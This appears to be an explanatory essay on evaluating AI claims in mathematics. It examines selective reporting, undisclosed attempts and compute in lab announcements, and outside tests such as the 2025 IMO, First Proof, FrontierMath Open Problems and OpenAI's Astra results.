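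Differences between hypotheses cannot explain the whole gap between ordinary papers and Registered Reports. Psychologists commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true and every study had 80% power, about 80% of the results would have been positive. An honest rate of 96% would require almost all the hypotheses to be true and average power of at least 96%. It is much more likely that negative results went unpublished, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they found something. For the Registered Reports, 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would give 44% positive results if about half the hypotheses were true, which is believable.

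Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. *Registered reports* (2019) examined 60 papers on extrasensory perception and moving objects by thought. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant. In the registered papers, 8.4% were, which is not reliably different from the 5% expected by chance. The difference in topics between the two groups did not explain the gap.

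Fixing the plan in advance, as Registered Reports do, does not seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes an experiment in which 353 researchers reviewed Registered Reports alongside ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports higher for rigour and about equal for novelty and creativity. This is modest evidence, since the comparison included only 29 Registered Reports.

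### A weaker theorem announced as the aim

An AI lab can switch outcomes too. Suppose a lab sets out to prove conjecture A, that every whole number has a certain property. After 50 attempts the model has not proved A, but one attempt contains a proof of a weaker result, B, that every prime number has the property. The lab announces that it asked its model to prove B and that the model succeeded. It publishes a Lean formalisation of B, which passes every check.

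B is true despite the switch, whereas a switched outcome in a drug trial may be a fluke. But readers will overestimate the model, because they will think it can solve the problems people set for it, when it failed at the only one it was given. They will also underestimate how easily the lab could have found something to announce. Suppose the lab would have gladly published any of 20 weaker versions of A, and the 50 attempts together had a 10% chance of proving each one, independently of the others. The chance of proving at least one was then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, even though the chance of proving B in particular was only 10%.

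Outsiders could detect the switch from the earliest dated version of a public entry, if the lab made the entry before the first attempt and stated A exactly, ideally as a formal statement in Lean. If the entry gave the aim only as progress on the property, B would fit it as well as A, just as several measures fitted "glycaemic control". The latest version would not be enough, since the lab could have replaced A with B after reading the output. The lab's own logs would contain A in the first instructions to the model, but outsiders would have to trust the lab to hand over all of them. If outsiders set the problem, their published question serves the same purpose as the entry.

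The lab could still announce B and take credit for it. It would only have to add that it had been trying to prove A, that 50 attempts had failed, and that it chose B after seeing what the model had produced.

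## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and First Proof

When outsiders set the problems, a lab cannot replace one that its model failed to solve. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students, is one such test. Contestants face six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved the same five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

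The public knew that the Olympiad had six problems and that both models had failed on the sixth. But the labs ran the models themselves, and the Olympiad's rules, which were written for students, do not cover most of what a lab can vary when it runs a model.

### What the labs said about their gold medals

Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, from the official wording of the problems and without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. OpenAI also published the proofs. Wei credited the result partly to "test-time compute scaling", which means using more compute at inference, but did not say how much the model used. OpenAI did not say how many attempts the model had made at each problem, or how the model had arrived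 at the proof it submitted.

Google DeepMind worked with the contest's organisers, whose coordinators graded its proofs. Its 2024 system had scored 28 points and needed more time than the students get, but the new one kept to the time limit. Google also disclosed that its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several solutions at once and combined them. The model could consult a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and its instructions included general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

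Readers could easily rate Google's result lower because of that list. OpenAI did say that its model had no stored solutions to look up, which is a real difference. But it said nothing about parallel attempts, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether Google's model had more help from them or Google had just disclosed more.

Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google's score, but the coordinators had read only the proofs. Like a Lean check, their grading established that the proofs were correct, but not how the labs had obtained them. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much compute the labs had used and whether people had been involved, and could not say whether the results were reproducible.

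In *IMO 2025*, the blogger sragavan99 (2025), one of the contest's volunteer graders, objected to companies' claims of official grading, arguing that asking a couple of graders for an opinion is different from submitting proofs through the contest's own channels. The post did not name the companies, and Google had the president's confirmation. The grader also wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions for such tests.

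### Tao's altered Olympiad

Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal, responded to the announcements with an analogy. Each country sends six students and a team leader. Tao listed seven changes to the format that would raise the students' scores, all of which would still have the students write the solutions. Students who might not win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the changed rules.

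| Tao's change to the contest | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Students get several days for each problem | Two sessions of four and a half hours |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier form | Official wording |
| Students use computers, textbooks or the internet | No tools or internet |
| All six work on one problem together | Nothing specific |
| The leader steers them towards promising approaches | Nothing specific |
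| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Nothing specific |
| A team without a good solution silently withdraws | Failure on the sixth problem reported |

OpenAI has a good defence against this list. The conditions it stated directly answer four of the seven points. Wei also said the model had followed the contestants' rules, which forbid hints and teamwork, so his statement answers two more if taken literally. These advantages would not win an ordinary student a gold medal either, since the great majority of students would score nothing even with all of them. Customers can also run many copies of a model at once, so it is not artificial for a lab to do the same.

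This is convincing if the claim is only that a model can solve IMO problems, but it doesn't show how reliably the model solves them or how much compute it uses. A time limit doesn't limit compute, since a thousand copies of a model running for four and a half hours do 4,500 hours of work, or about six months. Tao had anticipated this by imagining a machine that gives the students months to work while four and a half hours pass outside. OpenAI reported that its model solved five problems and failed one, but that isn't evidence that it would have announced a model that solved only two. Several companies tested models on the 2025 problems, and those with poor results had no duty to report them.

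Some entrants departed more clearly from the students' conditions. The start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs of five problems, and ByteDance solved four in Lean. These entries involved the first two changes on Tao's list. Scientific American notes that somebody had to restate the problems in a form the systems could use, and that the systems then needed days to solve them.

Tao declined to comment on any lab's self-reported competition result unless the lab had disclosed its method before the competition, in effect asking for preregistration.

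### MathArena's 128 answers per problem

MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, ran publicly available models on the same six problems and stated how many attempts it allowed. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), each model had four tries at each problem. For each try, it wrote 32 answers and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament to choose which to submit, for a total of 128 answers per problem. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem in at least one of its four tries and came fairly close on two others.

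Scientific American, however, reported that no public model in this test had produced a completely correct solution. This conflicts with Epoch AI's account, perhaps because Epoch AI took the best of the four tries and the magazine did not. Since MathArena's procedure was public, readers could at least see that the results could be counted in more than one way.

The comparison suggests, as Epoch AI concluded, that the experimental models were much more reliable than the public ones. Epoch AI noted that each lab could submit only one proof per problem and that all five proofs were free of logical gaps. But MathArena's models also submitted only one answer per try, chosen from 32 candidates. If the labs' models did something similar on a larger scale, part of the improvement came from compute and selection. A UCLA professor claimed a gold-medal score with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a harness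 and no further training. Nobody had independently verified that claim when Epoch AI reported it, but it is consistent with the gains MathArena saw from its own tournament.

The choice of problems limited what anyone could learn from the contest. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. The five that the models solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A model with a new ability would have shown it on a problem somewhat harder than those, but the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50. The organisers choose problems to rank students, so they had no reason to include one.

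### Ten unpublished lemmas in February 2026

Research problems are a better guide to whether a model can help mathematicians, but published ones may be in its training data. To avoid this, a group of 11 mathematicians started a project called First Proof. On 5 February 2026 they released ten lemmas, which are small theorems used to prove a larger result. They had proved all ten in their own research but had not published the proofs, which they withheld until 14 February. *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the group was frustrated with AI companies for claiming proofs without being open about how they had obtained them.

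First Proof's rules barred any mathematical input from people, but the participants ran their own models, and nobody checked whether they complied. Several submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations between mathematicians and a model (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, with several others still under review. OpenAI had first thought its proof of the second problem was probably right, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

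According to the same account, OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. OpenAI called the work a "fast sprint" and conceded that it was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. It published examples meant to simulate these interactions, but they show less than a full transcript would.

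The model also changed during the week, because OpenAI was still training it. An early version solved the ninth and tenth problems. A later one solved the sixth, and two days after that OpenAI had a proof of the fourth. The five proofs are therefore the combined score of more than one version. Trying each new version on the unsolved problems also adds attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many versions or attempts there were.

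The organisers had tested public models before the release. The models wrote confident proofs of all ten problems, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. These were also the two problems that OpenAI's model had solved first. The difference between two correct proofs and five may come from a better model, a week of human help or repeated attempts, and readers can't separate their effects using OpenAI's account. The account is still more informative than the company's IMO announcement, because readers know which kinds of help to allow for.

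### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves, under terms set out in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each entry had to be code that called publicly available models, though the code could be as simple as one prompt. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further input from anyone. Entrants had to let First Proof publish the code, logs and all output.

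Mathematicians supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Each contributor also wrote a statement in advance about how new the argument was, how the proof worked and how hard the problem had been. Before choosing the final ten, the contributors tried their problems on several public models, which solved none of the ten, so these were harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas would have been. One of the four entries ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the models tried. The other three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which was not, so the ten problems may have slightly favoured those three.

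Thirty experts graded the proofs, with two or three assigned to each, and didn't know which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a competent specialist to fix it without a further check. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written or failed to cite its sources.

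| System | Developer | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | UCLA | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Moonshot, the UCLA harness, received passing grades on the same five problems as ChatGPT, its underlying model, but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil did better than ChatGPT but cost 27 times as much, including $951 for one problem it failed to solve.

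ProofCouncil returned nothing for the sixth problem because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers caused the harness to stop. ChatGPT's answer to that problem came from a separate retry, and it passed. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed too, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. That is a sensible guess, but it counts a missing result as a success. First Proof later announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in June. This implied a June score of seven, which includes the assumed pass on the sixth problem. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to its model, so its score of one may be too low.

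Seven of the ten problems had a passing proof from at least one of four systems, but no single system had seven passing proofs in the June report.

The contributors' advance statements help explain what a pass meant. Richard Schwartz had adapted the second problem from his own published proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years, and that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by following his paper, and two of them reused its labels without citing it. Without his statement, a reader might have assumed that the systems had solved a problem that would take years without a known proof to follow. On the fifth problem, however, ProofCouncil found an argument that differed from the contributors'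 own and established a stronger intermediate result.

The statements also show that the time a problem takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The contributors of the sixth problem had worked on it on and off for four or five months, and ChatGPT proved it for $11. The fourth had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system came close to solving it.

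Moonshot's answer to Guth's problem proved a different, weaker theorem, and the referees rejected it. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem cited a paper by Guth for a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A referee who knows the field will catch a false citation like this, but a general reader probably won't.

### Who entered, and who did not

First Proof invited AI companies and academic teams, but OpenAI was the only company to agree to the terms, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Anthropic gave the project money but did not enter a model. The organisers also turned down offers to test the labs' most advanced internal models, Harvard FAS reports. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that a public service had to test models the public could use.

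That is a reasonable policy for a project that advises mathematicians, but it excludes the models behind most breakthrough announcements. OpenAI's February entry was an internal model still in training, so the June rules would have excluded it however carefully OpenAI had documented its work.

Anthropic did enter the third batch, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reported nine correct solutions out of ten for ProofCouncil, at a cost of $1,888, and seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at $36. Humanize, a harness running the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none for about $2,000. The organisers had introduced negative marks so that leaving a problem blank would score better than submitting a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tried another harness on the same problems, reproduces the official scores, including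 three correct solutions and five blanks for Anthropic's entry, Siege. Siege got 60% of its submitted proofs right but solved only 30% of the problems, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

A fourth harness, MerLean, solved four problems using GPT-6 Astra, which ProofCouncil also used, and a second OpenAI model. Systems using Astra scored four, seven and nine on the same ten problems, depending on how their developers had set them up. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the model behind Siege, while ProofCouncil also used another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's three out of ten is the score of one harness with one model, and shouldn't be read as the limit of what the company's models can do.

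Ten problems are also too few to measure small improvements. OpenAI's model went from five passes in June to seven in October. A model with an even chance on each problem would score seven or more about 17% of the time, so this rise is weak evidence of progress. The problems were also different, and October's could have proofs of up to 12 pages. The gap between nine and zero in October is far too large to be due to luck.

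### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Each First Proof batch can test new models only once, because the organisers publish the answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a standing list of problems that nobody had solved when they were added, so there was no solution for a model to have memorised. Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that the list can provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

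A computer program, the verifier, can check a proposed solution to every problem on the list. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had not found one, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

Most research problems require a general proof and cannot take this form. A verifier can also confirm only that an answer works. If the required object does not exist, no model can score on that problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in this sense. The list had 50 problems in July, so by that estimate 30 to 45 were solvable. A model that solved 15 would have solved 30% of the list, but between a third and a half of the solvable problems.

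Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to the list. In March 2026 it removed a problem for which an AI had produced a solution, because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing in its own right. In July it removed two problems whose verifiers could miss correct answers and a third that, in hindsight, was not notable enough. It removed another in September. These may all be sound decisions, but removing a problem after somebody has solved it changes the success rate, much as dropping a trial from an analysis changes the result. Readers can use the log to put such problems back in and recalculate the rate.

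Epoch AI also had to decide who had solved a problem. It originally credited AI only when a model had worked entirely on its own, and counted every other solution as human. In August a team of people working with AI solved a problem about whether a polynomial equation can have the symmetry group M23. One member said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning cleanly. Epoch AI recorded the solution as human. The next day it provisionally recorded the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, although the credit went to three people and Claude.

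On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It had seen several solutions in which people actively directed a model through many rounds and probably would not have succeeded without it. The new label is more accurate than either of the old ones. For anyone who needs a simple split, Epoch AI advises counting these solutions as AI's, though its earlier rule counted them as human. Anyone plotting AI solutions over time should apply one rule throughout, or the rule change will make the line jump in September.

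The list shows how many problems there are, but not how many attempts AI systems have made on them. In June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. It also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A lab with a verifier can privately test thousands of candidate answers and announce only the one that works.

### Problems drawn at random

Experts chose the problems in all these tests, and their choices affect the score. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used randomly selected problems instead. The researchers collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, kept those that seemed open, and sampled 200 papers, taking one conjecture from each. Three OpenAI models then worked on the conjectures in sequence. Each later model received the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved, along with the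 previous model's attempts.

The first model proposed a proof or a counterexample for 82 of the 200 conjectures, the second for another 26 and the third for another 17, for a total of 125, or about 62%. Each stage typically cost less than $2 per conjecture. The best model resolved 3% of the 68 problems that Bloom picked for *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Much of that gap comes from how hard the problems are, but the standard of proof also differs. Bloom's problems required a Lean proof. For the random sample, Jenne and colleagues had a fresh copy of the same model review each answer, and 84% passed, which leaves roughly 105 resolutions that no expert has confirmed. Some of the counterexamples only exploited a careless statement. In one case the model refuted a conjecture with the trivial group (the group with one element), which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. If experts refereed the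 answers, a random sample would give a much better estimate of how often AI can settle an ordinary conjecture. It would still be of little use for judging how AI does on famous problems, which are too rare to turn up in a sample of 200.

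## OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of Astra, a model it had not yet released. As in most breakthrough announcements, the lab chose the problems, ran the model and decided which results to publish. Outsiders could check the proofs, which OpenAI published in full with Lean formalisations, but they could not work out how often Astra succeeds or what a success costs.

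### What OpenAI published

In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company called the ten results "a selection".

| Subject | What Astra produced |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions |
| Binary and spherical codes | Much tighter limits on the size of codes whose words must differ by a set amount |
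| Non-sofic groups | Proof that such groups exist |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof |
| Arithmetic circuits | A higher minimum for the work needed to compute the permanent of a matrix |
| Quantum parallel repetition | Proof that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Proof that even rough answers to this problem, which is related to cryptography, are hard to compute |
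| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | A proof in every dimension |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A solution to Erdős problem 183 |
| Extremal graph theory | Solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The non-sofic group attracted the most attention. A group is the mathematical description of a set of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and every group anyone had examined since had turned out to be sofic.

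SiliconANGLE's headline, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), claims more than OpenAI did. Astra did not solve ten problems in the ordinary sense, because the results on sphere packing, codes and circuits improve known limits without finding the true values. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, still called the ten results "big news".

According to OpenAI, Astra produced the mathematical arguments, people used the same model to write them up as papers, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The papers fill 249 pages. SiliconANGLE reports that the Lean files do not contain "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

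OpenAI also released the model's account of how it reached each proof. Willison describes these accounts as reconstructions from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. They resemble journal articles more than laboratory notebooks, because the model wrote them after it had succeeded, and only for the problems it solved. Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on quantum parallel repetition, found the account of that proof "interesting but opaque", with an unexplained leap at the crucial step.

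### What the $2,000 covers

The most widely repeated figure was the roughly $2,000 that OpenAI gave as the price of all the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems". (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.) OpenAI gave one total for "these problems", so SiliconANGLE was right to read it as the price for all ten, an average of about $200 each. Willison read it as up to $2,000 per problem.

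OpenAI calculated the $2,000 figure using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was already selling, because Astra had no public price. The figure seems to leave out the cost of the tokens used to write the papers and formalise the proofs, which OpenAI described as later steps. It also excludes the salaries of the people who chose the problems and prepared the manuscripts.

It is unclear whether the total includes failed attempts at the ten problems. If Astra solved a problem on its tenth attempt, the tokens "needed" could be those of all ten attempts or only the last. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, read the total as the cost of the successful solutions alone. The difference can be large. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test of the released version, GPT-6 Astra, all the attempts cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest successful runs.

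The announcement did not mention any problems that Astra had failed to solve. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, separately wrote "yes we did try other major problems without success", according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog. Brown added that Astra had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, and that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could spend far more. His admission was useful because it showed that Astra had tried more than the ten problems announced. But he did not say how many others there were, which ones, or how many times Astra had tried them.

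OpenAI did not publish its prompts either. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said in the Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* that the prompts would help people judge how useful the method might be on other problems. If a prompt suggests a technique rather than only stating the problem, the model has not done all the mathematics itself. Barro also compared the $2,000 to the price of a winning lottery ticket, which leaves out what the winner spent on losing tickets.

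### Success rates and costs for three invented totals

Suppose OpenAI spent the same amount on every problem, whether or not Astra solved it. The ten published results cost $2,000, so each problem would have cost $200. The table shows what follows if OpenAI tried 20, 100 or 500 problems. These three numbers are invented, and for simplicity each of the ten results counts as one solved problem.

| Problems tried | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
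|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $4,000 | $400 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 500 | 2% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The cost per solved problem is the cost of trying one problem divided by the success rate, so at 2% it is $200 ÷ 0.02, or $10,000.

A mathematics department might read the announcement and set aside $2,000 for ten comparable problems of its own. The department could expect five solutions at a 50% success rate and one at a 10% rate. At a 2% rate, it would have an 82% chance of getting none.

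These costs are probably too low, because a run that finds a proof can stop early, while a run that finds nothing uses its whole budget. If each unsolved problem cost $1,000 instead of $200, the cost per solved problem would be $1,200, $9,200 or $49,200. Even $49,200 might be a good price for answering a question that specialists had been unable to answer since 1999. For anyone with a problem to solve, the unknown success rate matters more than the cost.

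A rumour put the real total at about 500. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a blog that attributed the number to talk among mathematicians in San Francisco. This is anonymous hearsay, so it is weak evidence.

In a similar case, Google DeepMind disclosed how many problems its system had attempted. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reported that the system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The cost figure is ambiguous. If they spent $300 on each of the 353 problems, they spent about $106,000, or $11,800 per solution. If $300 was the cost of each solved problem, the nine solutions cost $2,700, and the cost of the failures is unknown.

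### Five of the ten problems solved again

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, a model that was already public. He reported that it solved five of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help. The AI critic Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having a control group. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suspected that the ten results came from a concerted effort to elicit the model's best performance, and that Sol could have achieved some of them.

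Alpöge's test is good evidence that models people could already use could solve some of the ten problems. It does not show that Fable is half as good as Astra, because the list contained only problems that Astra had solved. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems to get these ten, Astra's success rate would be 10%. Fable's five successes would be 5% of the 100, but Fable might also have solved some of the other 90. Alpöge also knew that every problem on the list had a solution a model could find, and OpenAI did not know this when it chose them.

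A fair comparison would run both models on OpenAI's complete list of problems with the same budget, which only OpenAI could do because nobody else had the list. Mowshowitz thought the company should have given Sol the same problems with a similar budget, and suggested it hadn't because the result would have made worse marketing. Without that comparison, readers could not tell how much of the achievement came from a better model and how much from someone deciding to attempt the problems.

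### Earlier papers and a changed sentence

OpenAI first wrote that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians objected that two of the best-known results depended on recent papers.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016 and that OpenAI had presented as its own. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he argued that OpenAI had in effect plagiarised his research. Miller has a personal stake in the accusation, and as Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) pointed out, no journal or research-integrity body had ruled on it.

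The complaint about the non-sofic group was milder. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and some colleagues found that Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper, but he objected that the company's publicity left them out. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". He had been trying since 2019 to make the same strategy work, and he admired how efficiently Astra had done it.

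OpenAI's "no progress" claim is easier to defend, if read literally, than its critics allowed. Nobody had constructed a non-sofic group before, and Harvey reports that the sphere-packing limit had not improved since 1978. The earlier papers had supplied methods without changing the main result. But most readers would take "no progress" to mean that researchers were stuck, and those working on non-sofic groups were not.

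OpenAI replaced the sentence with a statement that Astra had solved or made progress on long-standing open problems. Il Foglio found both versions in the web archive. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) still quoted OpenAI's more modest phrase "substantial progress".

An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper that week, in line with standard academic practice. This plan is reasonable, since mathematicians often add a missing citation after a colleague points it out. But the statement did not address Miller's charge that the omission was deliberate.

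The earlier papers matter for judging Astra's ability as well as for giving people credit. They suggest that Astra is very good at combining published ideas that their authors had not yet connected. If specialists had made no headway on soficity since 1999, a solution would instead suggest that Astra can succeed where nobody knows how to proceed. A forecaster who knows this history would expect more successes on problems with a promising recent literature and be less confident about problems that need a new theory. Lean can't help with this judgment because it checks the steps of a proof, not where they came from.

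OpenAI had already made a more serious mistake of this kind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then one of its vice presidents, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) recounts that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Bloom, who had listed the problems as open on his website because he did not know of those papers, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The model's search was still useful, since finding existing solutions can save a mathematician months of work. Astra's ten results, by contrast, were new theorems, although some were proved with existing methods.

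It is easy to mistake a known result for a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977, and Barreto admitted the error. Feng and colleagues handled this better with their 13 solutions by reporting the four new ones separately from the nine that their system had found in forgotten papers.

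### The unit distance problem

OpenAI had handled the earlier literature better in May 2026, when it announced that an internal model had solved the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In his best arrangement, based on a square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

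Before the announcement, OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a simplified version and identified the earlier work behind its main ideas. Readers therefore had the proof, an independent check and the relevant literature at the same time. In August, specialists had to trace the literature after the headlines had appeared. (Yuen had received the write-up of the quantum result a couple of days early but had been too busy to read it.)

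One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and eventually getting lucky. He did not claim that this had happened, and checking would require knowing how much the model had tried.

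OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many. Alon and colleagues state in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. "In one shot" could mean that the first run succeeded, or that one run among many produced the whole proof.

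After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of inference compute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the internal model succeeded only about half the time, even with the largest budget. At that rate, four independent runs would have a 94% chance of at least one success, so OpenAI would not have needed exceptional luck. These measurements are much more informative than a single success, but they cover only one problem, which OpenAI already knew the model could solve, and not the rest of the collection.

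*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) points out that the exact model, the prompt and any harness remained unknown, and argues for publishing all of them. OpenAI did say that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies. Soon afterwards Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the public model GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. Without the original prompt, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the internal model had also received a hint.

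### The cycle double cover conjecture

Two months later, OpenAI did publish a prompt. On 10 July 2026 it released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line is the only link between two parts of the network, you can choose a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

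The two-page instructions in OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* reveal a good deal about the conditions of the run:

- The model was to assume that a complete proof existed.
- It could use up to 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel), and was to keep most of them unaware of the currently favoured approach.
- Other agents had to attack every candidate proof, using a list of errors specific to this problem.
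- The model was to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and could search the web only for background and standard theorems.
- Partial results did not count.

The instruction to assume a proof gave the model information about which side of the question to work on. Gowers, discussing the unit distance problem, treats "look for a counterexample" as a real hint, and a valuable one when most experts believe there isn't one. OpenAI did not say whether it had also run a version of the July prompt that asked for a disproof. The list of errors is also human assistance. Boldt thought that experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls must have written it.

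The prompt also affects how to interpret the running time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the model finished in just under an hour. With 64 agents working in parallel, that could amount to more than 60 hours of work by a single agent.

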